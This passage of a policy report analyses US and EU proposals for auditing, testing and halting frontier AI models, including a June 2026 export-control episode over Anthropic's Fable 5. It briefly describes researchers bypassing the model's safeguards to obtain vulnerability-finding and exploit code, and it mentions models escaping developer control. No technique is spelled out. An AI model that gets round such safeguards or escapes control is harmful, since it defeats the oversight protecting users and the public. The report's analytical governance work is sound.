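| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois: the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, needs no licence and cannot be paid according to the result. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not satisfy the auditor with an empty one. The fine is up to $1 million for each day of a violation, which is about 2% of daily sales for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. SB 53 has no daily fine.

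An IVO would have the harder job of judging whether a company's framework and practices are good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. This avoids writing technical standards into a statute, but two IVOs could weigh the same benefits and risks differently, and the bill lets a company choose its IVO.

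The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time so that the company could not soften a report before the government saw it. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. The company would publish a redacted version of each regular report, but the Under Secretary could see the full text and rule on whether the redactions went too far.

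The bill does not itself require a company to follow an IVO's recommendations. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until those rules exist, a company could answer every critical report on time, change little, and face no penalty for the unsafe practice itself.

| Question | Illinois audit | FRONTIER annual audit | FRONTIER IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
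| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company | The company, from licensed IVOs |
| Who licenses the auditor? | Nobody | Nobody | The Under Secretary |
| What is the test? | State law and the company's framework | The company's framework | Whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| May pay depend on the result? | No | No | Left to future conflict-of-interest rules |
| Who can contest redactions? | No special procedure | No special procedure | Federal and state officials |

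### How an IVO could lose its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence from the AI industry or if it seriously departed from its approved plan. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, and that the company had failed to act. This is the bill's strongest incentive for honesty, because an IVO that gives no written warning of a problem puts its whole business at risk.

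King also argues that competition will reward good IVOs, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers also prefer auditors who charge less and find fewer faults, so competition could produce the same leniency as in Gujarat unless the Under Secretary checks the IVOs' work. The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding. This is close to a back-check, but the bill does not require these assessments or say that they should be random.

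The bill also weakens the discipline on licensed IVOs by protecting them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. If a model that an IVO had approved caused $50 billion in damage but hurt nobody, the IVO would owe nothing. Some protection is defensible, because a small auditor could never pay for such a disaster and might refuse the work. But immunity makes the bill depend more on the threat of losing a licence, which is weak when an auditor has few clients.

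### Emergency orders and state law

If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The first order could last at most 45 days. A longer order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need fresh evidence. A company could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and could challenge a longer order in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

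The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies might value this limit as much as they dislike the power, because the government restricted new models unpredictably in June 2026. The procedure's weak point is the first 45 days, when a court could hear a constitutional challenge but not a complaint that the Secretary had misjudged the evidence.

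The July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On that reading, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place. The bar would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would start a year later, so companies might have neither duty in the meantime. The Illinois law is a gentler model because it lets a company comply with an equivalent federal law instead.

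A revised outline followed in late 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's December comparison of the federal bills describes the FRONTIER Act as leaving stronger state laws in place, which the July text would not do. If the sponsors keep that change, it would close the gap and let states set stricter rules than the federal government.

Congress has not passed the bill. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI said in September it supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for independent audits.

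King supports the bill but finds two faults in its coverage. A company that spends well over $10 billion on research before it has sold anything would escape IVO assessment, because the highest tier requires both spending and revenue. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power. Congress could fix both faults with small wording changes.

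### Finding enough auditors

The most immediate objection is that too few people can do this work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. If the highest tier of the FRONTIER Act covered eight companies and each needed a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, those teams alone would require 48 full-time experts. Even that many may be hard to hire, because labs compete for the same people and can usually pay them more.

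The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract specialised work, such as biological testing, while remaining responsible for it. Developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first one with spare capacity received its licence. But that one licence would start the year for every developer, so several companies could end up waiting for the same auditor.

King hopes that engineers will leave the labs to work for IVOs. They would know where to look for problems, but some would still own shares in a former employer or hope to return to one. A strict rule on independence would exclude many of the people best able to do the job. A better rule might require them to sell their shares and bar them from assessing their former employer for a few years, though there are so few labs that even this would leave them few others to assess.

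Labs also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow restrictions such as on-site reading, and the federal bill exempts IVO reports from public-records requests. These precautions make sense, but a company could misuse them to make an auditor's work slow and awkward. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to report any material limit on its access, so officials would at least know about it.

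Cost is a weaker objection. A company in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier spends at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A limited audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues price at up to $600,000, repeated every year, would cost less than 0.2% of that spending.

### Capture and box-ticking

Critics of licensing also worry about capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who supervise it. Under California's law, working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies must help develop the criteria for auditors. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but they could write criteria that suit their employers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. State attorneys general could also receive reports and sue companies, so a federal official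 who favored the industry could not block every case.

The opposite danger is an auditor who checks every formal requirement but misses the risks the audit is meant to catch. This danger is greater in Illinois than under the FRONTIER Act, because Illinois auditors check compliance without judging whether the company's framework is strong enough. The federal bill tries to avoid the problem by asking IVOs for a judgement. But *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that the bill still lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. If a lab writes down its reasons for a launch only when the auditor asks, it can give better reasons than it had at the time. Requiring labs to record each major safety decision on the day they make it would take little effort and give auditors more reliable evidence.

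Congress could also follow Gujarat more closely by having companies pay into a central fund, the Under Secretary assign IVOs at random, and government testers repeat a random sample of the IVOs' work. Random assignment needs several qualified firms, which may not exist for some years. Until then, a fixed term that the company cannot end early would have much of the same effect, because the IVO could not lose its current contract over a critical report. A ban on renewal would also remove the temptation to please the company near the end of the term.

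These repairs would need capable public staff. The earlier draft would have given CAISI a dedicated budget and let it pay technical experts above normal government rates. The July bill does neither for the office that would license the IVOs, although that office would have to judge whether their methods were good enough.

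## Government access to models and the power to stop a release

An auditor can report a dangerous model, but someone else has to keep it off the market. In most industries a government does this, and to do it well it needs three separate powers: to test a model to learn what it can do, to demand records showing what the company knew and when, and to delay or stop a release. A government can hold any of these powers without the others. Officials who can only test may find that a model helps amateurs make weapons but be unable to stop the company from launching it. If they can stop a release but can't test the model, they have to rely on what the company or its rivals tell them.

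### Who can test, inspect or stop a model

| Body | Test a model | Demand records | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | If the lab agrees | No | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the same department | Relies on CAISI | In export-control cases | Claimed in June 2026, through export licences |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the lab agrees | No | No |
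| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, backed by fines |

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. On 2 June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 added another voluntary route, which labs can decline without breaking the law. It lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use (S&P Global, 2026).

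The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, also depends on the labs' consent for access to their models. It helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). British access also depends on the US government. Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including British officials, from using the model.

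The European Commission has the widest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. Article 93 lets the Commission require new safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It also lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses.

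The Commission does not appear to have ordered any frontier lab to withdraw a model. It may have used milder powers, such as requesting documents, which it can do without announcing it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an opinion article from spring 2026, pointed out that neither the Act nor the guidance on complying with it specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The start of enforcement did not change this. So although the Commission has the power to order a withdrawal and a procedure for doing so, officials would have to argue about how much risk is too much while the model was on sale.

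### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. It offered Fable to the public with its strongest safeguards yet against misuse in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners who used it to defend software.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to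 check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

Amazon researchers had raised the alarm after finding a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government could have repeated the comparison.

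Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let approved American organisations use Mythos again but kept the restrictions on Fable. The same day, at the government's request, though not under an order, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" in a statement quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It had complained that such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

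Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended a few days later. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the danger that the technology would reach an adversary, but the public did not see the evaluation. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Two weeks later Bailey wrote that there was still no official notice of what had triggered the restrictions or what had ended them.

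### The government's case for acting

Officials had good reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was the same model underneath, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. An official who learned of a bypass could not immediately know whether it was trivial or would unlock everything the safeguards blocked. Publishing the details might also have helped attackers.

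Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. BIS had not consulted the State, Defense and Energy departments, but Kessler pointed out that this kind of letter did not require consultation. S&P Global reports that when a Republican member asked about the agency's policies, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

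His defence is more convincing for the first weekend than for the two weeks that followed. Once technical staff had met, officials could have written down what they feared and what would satisfy them. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the order implied were inadequate. Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job, so what CAISI had told BIS before 12 June matters, but neither body has published that.

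In under three weeks, the order led Anthropic to train a new classifier and to promise the government earlier access to powerful models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Critics relying on a published safety framework had never obtained so much from a lab that quickly.

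### What the missing procedure cost

Lutnick's order was aimed at foreign nationals but cut off everyone, including American companies that used the models to find flaws in their own software. A week's notice might have given Anthropic time to find a narrower fix, such as turning off Fable's cybersecurity functions. Other models that could reproduce the alarming demonstration stayed on sale, so the order did little to stop an attacker who wanted that ability.

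The legal basis was also uncertain. Congress wrote the export-control laws mainly for goods and technical information that leave the country. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely did not count as an export. A bill to extend the law to remote access was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so it is poorly suited to a power that needs a right of appeal.

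The episode also put an implied threat behind requests for voluntary cooperation. When asked how the government could make the next lab cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. A lab in that position does not know what would trigger export controls, so it may agree to almost anything, and outsiders cannot see what it agreed to. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what legal authority it had to request changes to a model under threat of a penalty, and asked for the records of such requests.

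The senators also warned, in a letter published in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order. This is weak evidence, since investors may have had other reasons to buy, and the senators gave no figures for customers who switched. But a hospital or bank that has once lost a model without warning has a reason to keep a substitute ready, such as a Chinese open-weight model, which no government can switch off.

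In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was asking Congress to give the government a permanent power that the company could easily have opposed as unnecessary. This went further than saying it would prefer a better regulator, as companies facing one often do.

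### The bills in Congress

Senators have proposed several versions of such a power, and they differ most over whether the government could act on what it finds.

| Proposal | Access before release | What the government could do next | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley) | Mandatory Energy Department testing | Fine developers who don't comply at least $1 million a day | Sent to committee in September 2025 |
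| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | 21 days, for the National Security Agency (NSA) | No approval power; fines for withholding access | Introduced in summer 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | 45 days, for an AI Safety Board | Enforce technical standards and security controls | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September 2026 |
| Draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Developers' work with government testers under negotiation | Block an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court | Stalled in late September 2026, with no published text |

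Under Warner's first bill, a lab would have to give the NSA access to a model for testing at least 21 days before release, but the government could neither withhold approval nor require safeguards, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Officials who found a serious danger could warn the operators of power grids and banks, and could try to persuade the lab to wait. If the lab refused, they might use export controls again.

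Warner's second bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. It would require developers to have safety plans and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal answer to the growing number of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Two days later Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

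Cruz was meanwhile negotiating his own bill with John Thune, the majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Under a duty of care, the company chooses its safeguards, but others can later judge whether the choice was reasonable. The bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests (Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). By the end of September the talks had stopped, and Cruz expected no committee vote before the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks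 stall out in Senate*). None of the four proposals had become law by early December.

Cruz blocked Warner's bill on the same day that Trump and six companies signed the White House accord. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked on the Senate floor whether companies approaching enormous share sales would really regulate themselves. Two weeks earlier, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports had made a similar argument to Senate leaders. The coalition wanted the government to set binding standards and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weak federal ones.

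Most of these proposals take effect at release, including the plan in Just Security, which compares a pause before release to a stress test for banks. The article presents it as an advantage that regulators could not interfere with training or internal testing. But such a power would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover development and internal use, so they are better suited to that kind of accident.

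### A measure of risk and a ladder of responses

In June the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since drafted a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It asks four questions:

1. How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
2. For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
3. How little skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
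4. How easily can someone find the technique?

Suppose officials score each of the four criteria from 0 to 3. On Anthropic's account of the June finding, the first score would be 0, because weaker models could do the same. The second might be 1, the third might be 3, because the technique only involved asking the model to read some code and fix it, and the fourth might be 2. These scores add up to 6 out of 12, which sounds fairly serious, but multiplying them gives 0 because the first score is 0. Multiplying reflects the fact that a technique that gives an attacker nothing new is harmless, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's outline left open how to combine the scores, and in this case that choice would decide whether a government should act. Officials might also dispute the 0 if classified tests showed that Fable found flaws much faster than other models did.

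The scores cover only jailbreaks, so they would not help with a model that escapes its developer's control or one whose ordinary answers are dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected more broadly that the main requirements of OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". If Congress left the choice of measure to a regulator, it could require the regulator to publish one before using the power outside an emergency.

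Applied to jailbreaks and loss of control, Bailey's ladder of preset responses might look like this.

| What testers find | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Users gain nothing that other public tools lack | The lab fixes the fault and reports back | 30 days |
| Users gain real help with one kind of attack | The lab blocks the technique and government testers try again | 7 days |
| Users gain help with many kinds of attack | Only vetted customers may use the model | Written reasons in 3 days, hearing within 14 |
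| Severe harm is under way, or the developer has lost control | Full suspension, including inside the lab | Immediate, lapsing after 14 days unless a court extends it |

If Anthropic described the Amazon finding correctly, it belonged on the first step, but the government's response was close to the last. If officials had evidence that the finding belonged on a higher step, they would have had to identify that step and defend their choice.

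The time limits reflect the rising cost of a suspension. Suppose that suspending a model for 14 days costs the lab and its customers $300 million, and that the suspension might prevent a $30 billion disaster. It is worth doing if the chance of preventing the disaster is more than 1%. At the same daily rate, a 90-day suspension costs about $1.9 billion, and the chance would have to exceed 6.4%. Officials can therefore reasonably act on weak evidence for a few days, but they should need much better evidence to continue. Lutnick's order lasted "until further notice", so the government never had to produce better evidence.

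### Notice, reasons and appeal

Outside emergencies, a lab needs enough notice to respond to the evidence and propose a narrower remedy. The five senators asked for this in August, along with deadlines for decisions and a way to have them reconsidered. Even in an emergency, officials can send the technical evidence with the order. On 12 June Anthropic had received only verbal evidence and had to work out which report the order was based on.

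Secrecy makes it harder for the government to explain its decisions, because a full explanation might reveal how to bypass a safeguard or how officials learned of a threat. Officials could publish which step of the ladder a finding had reached and which tests the model had failed, and send the details to the company and to a judge with a security clearance. The senators accepted a similar division when they asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex.

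An appeal against a restriction has to be quick, because an ordinary lawsuit would barely have begun in the 18 days that the June restrictions lasted. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, especially when they can't assess the technical evidence themselves. A small panel of judges with its own technical advisers could hear a case within days. It would be most useful when a lab disputed whether comparable models were as dangerous as its own, since the panel could order the same test for each model.

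### Security, politics and delay

Each additional copy of a model's weights is another that someone could steal. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, Warner's first bill would require developers to give the NSA the weights and details of how the model runs, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply. The NSA protects secrets better than most organisations, but in 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from it, and the WannaCry attackers used one of them a month later. Labs have had breaches too, reportedly including unauthorised access to an earlier Mythos model in April 2026. The government could avoid most of the extra risk by testing on the lab's premises or through a secure connection. It would need its own copy only if it did not trust the lab to supply the real model.

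A government could also use the power against companies it dislikes. Just Security had described the administration and Anthropic as openly at odds weeks before the June order. That does not show that politics motivated Lutnick. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model that month, but Anthropic received an order with threats of prosecution rather than a request. The government gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treated the companies differently because of the danger of their models or because of its relationships with them. Favouritism would be easier to spot if the government published thresholds that applied equally to comparable models, and fixed terms for decision-makers would help prevent it.

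Waiting periods can cost labs money even when officials behave well. Warner's 45-day period is slightly longer than the six-week delay that cost the lab in the earlier example $200 million. The actual delay would often be shorter, because government testers could start working alongside the lab's staff when the model was nearly finished. Rivals would also have to wait, which would remove much of the commercial harm to any one lab. It is harder to decide which changes should restart the waiting period. If every update did, labs would postpone security fixes, but if none did, a lab could submit a weak version and improve it after the test. A sensible rule would let labs release safeguards immediately and require a new test for any substantial gain in capability.

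### Staff who can judge, and the 737 MAX

Bailey doubts that the federal government has the in-house expertise to evaluate frontier models quickly enough, and wants a stronger CAISI with direct links to the national security agencies. BIS wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But Kessler testified that CAISI assesses the models. If so, the money would pay for more enforcement but would not improve judgement about when to enforce.

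After the June episode, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators, provide computing power for their tests and contribute evaluation tools. Working with people who know how the safeguards work, CAISI could do more testing and do it sooner, but it would depend partly on Anthropic's resources to evaluate Anthropic.

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying new designs on its behalf, because it could never hire enough specialists to do everything itself. Boeing employees therefore helped certify the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push its nose down based on a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. Key FAA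 officials did not learn the full extent of the change. False sensor readings set off the software on two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

A House transportation committee report in September 2020 described the conflict of interest. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA had the legal power to refuse a certificate throughout, but did not know it had a reason to do so.

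The crashes do not show that a regulator should refuse a company's help. Delegated certification had produced many safe aircraft, and an agency without access to Boeing's engineers would have understood MCAS even less. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform but restricted it for the newest and most critical features. The reform requires the FAA to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react before delegating that work.

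For frontier AI, a similar rule would let lab employees run the equipment and explain the model while government staff chose the tests, read the raw results and made the decision. The lab would have to report any later change to the model's abilities or safeguards, because the FAA missed a late change. Lab employees would need a way to contact the regulator directly and protection if they used it. Unlike in aviation, nearly every important feature of a frontier model is new, so a rule against delegating the review of new features would leave CAISI with most of the work. CAISI would then have to compete with the labs and private auditors for the same small group of specialists while offering government pay.

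## Common rules for competing companies

A lab that delays a launch for safety loses some revenue because customers have to wait, and more because some of them go to a rival. The lab in the earlier example lost $200 million by launching six weeks late. Suppose $50 million of that came from the wait and $150 million from customers who went to rivals. If every rival had to build the same safeguards before launching, the delay would cost the lab only $50 million. The lab might then keep a safety rule that it would have dropped if rivals didn't have to follow it.

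But a common rule also makes cheating more tempting, because a lab that launches early can take customers from all the labs that wait. Each player in the two-lab game likewise did best by dropping the rule while the other kept it. Competitors who only promise each other to wait will therefore be nervous. They need assurance that no important competitor can stay out and that a lab caught breaking the rule will be penalized enough to regret it.

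### Three ways to bind an industry

The labs have had a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. Its members compare testing methods and share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Thomas points out that every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to it, but that it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is also industry-run, but its rules are binding and a government agency supervises it. Companies cannot do business in the regulated market without joining.

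In April 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a third design, "regulatory markets". The government sets a goal, such as a ceiling on serious accidents, and licenses several private regulators. Every company must hire one, which writes the detailed rules and supervises the company. The government checks whether each regulator is meeting the goal and withdraws the licence of any that isn't. Unlike ordinary auditors, who apply somebody else's standard, these regulators compete to develop better ones. The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act closely resemble these regulators, and King traces the bill's approach to Hadfield and Clark.

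| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Supervised SRO | Regulatory market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company take part? | No | Yes | Yes, but it chooses its regulator |
| Who writes the detailed rules? | Members, as guidance | The SRO, with agency approval | Each private regulator |
| Who can punish a breach? | Nobody | The SRO and the agency | The private regulator, under its licence |
| Who checks the rule-writer? | Nobody | The agency | The government, by measuring results |

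A regulatory market works best when the government can measure results. It can count crashes by self-driving cars, but AI catastrophes are too rare to judge regulators by. If the goal is to keep the chance of a disaster below one in 1,000 a year and a lenient regulator lets it rise to one in 100, there is still about a 90% chance of ten years without a disaster. In that case, the lenient regulator will look as good as a strict one while charging its clients less.

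The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' tests instead of waiting for results. Thomas objects that it would then have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the private regulators' work. He proposes that a single SRO either do the audits or set rules about how auditors work, which are easier to verify. But the SRO would have no competitors, so if it chose a poor test, the whole industry would use it.

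### How FINRA works

American finance has had supervised self-regulatory organizations (SROs) since 1934. Most AI proposals copy one of them, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A company that wants to list its shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but a brokerage firm and its individual representatives must join FINRA to trade securities for customers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Their fees fund its budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA.

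The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Within limits that the SEC sets, FINRA writes the rules on matters such as ethical conduct, record-keeping and how firms supervise their staff. FINRA files a substantial new rule with the SEC, the public comments, and the SEC approves or rejects it. This often takes a few months, and the law lets the SEC extend it to 240 days. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. Under this system, only a minor change could have taken effect in the few weeks that OpenAI took to assess Astra.

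FINRA also inspects its members and investigates suspected breaches. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. A firm that loses before a FINRA hearing panel can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The order of these steps matters because American courts limit, on constitutional grounds, how much government power a private body can exercise on its own. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington blocked FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI regulator built the same way might struggle to ban a lab immediately, so the supervising agency would need its own emergency power.

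### What Thomas and Hassabis propose

In April 2026 Thomas proposed that Congress create a new agency to supervise a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for frontier AI. Every company above certain thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending would have to join. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO instead of creating a new organisation. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Members would lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the rules, and their fees would let the SRO pay market wages, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cannot do.

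In Thomas's example, a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer must then run further safety tests and submit the results. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to improve its safeguards or the SRO blocks the release. A developer that releases the model anyway faces a fine and the model's suspension, and if the SRO does nothing, the agency can sue. The SRO could replace an outdated benchmark on the fast track. A new duty, such as spending a minimum share of revenue on safety, would need public comment and the agency's approval.

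Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for an American standards body that would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models for dangerous abilities. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. It would eventually write secret tests so that labs could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

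Thomas would choose members partly by how much computing power and money they use, while Hassabis would cover any model that scored high enough on a set of benchmarks. Benchmarks would cover cheaply trained models that a spending threshold could miss even though they are as capable as expensive ones. But someone has to test a model before knowing whether it qualifies, and a developer could try to avoid the rules by publishing low scores.

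The proposals also differ in how much of a company's internal work they would cover. FINRA regulates its members' daily conduct. Hassabis's body would mainly test finished models, and would only encourage labs to adopt practices such as strong internal security and vetting of key staff. It would therefore have little control over an internal accident like the Hugging Face breach. Thomas's SRO could write rules for internal testing, although most of his examples also concern release.

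Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to have a board with an independent majority and to be working before the end of 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) contrasts his proposal with Dario Amodei's preference for a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft. Both chief executives accept that Washington should regulate their companies, but they disagree about who should hold the authority.

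### A standards body without the government

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a shared standards body before Amodei's 12 September call for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after that call and credited the idea to Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

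Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

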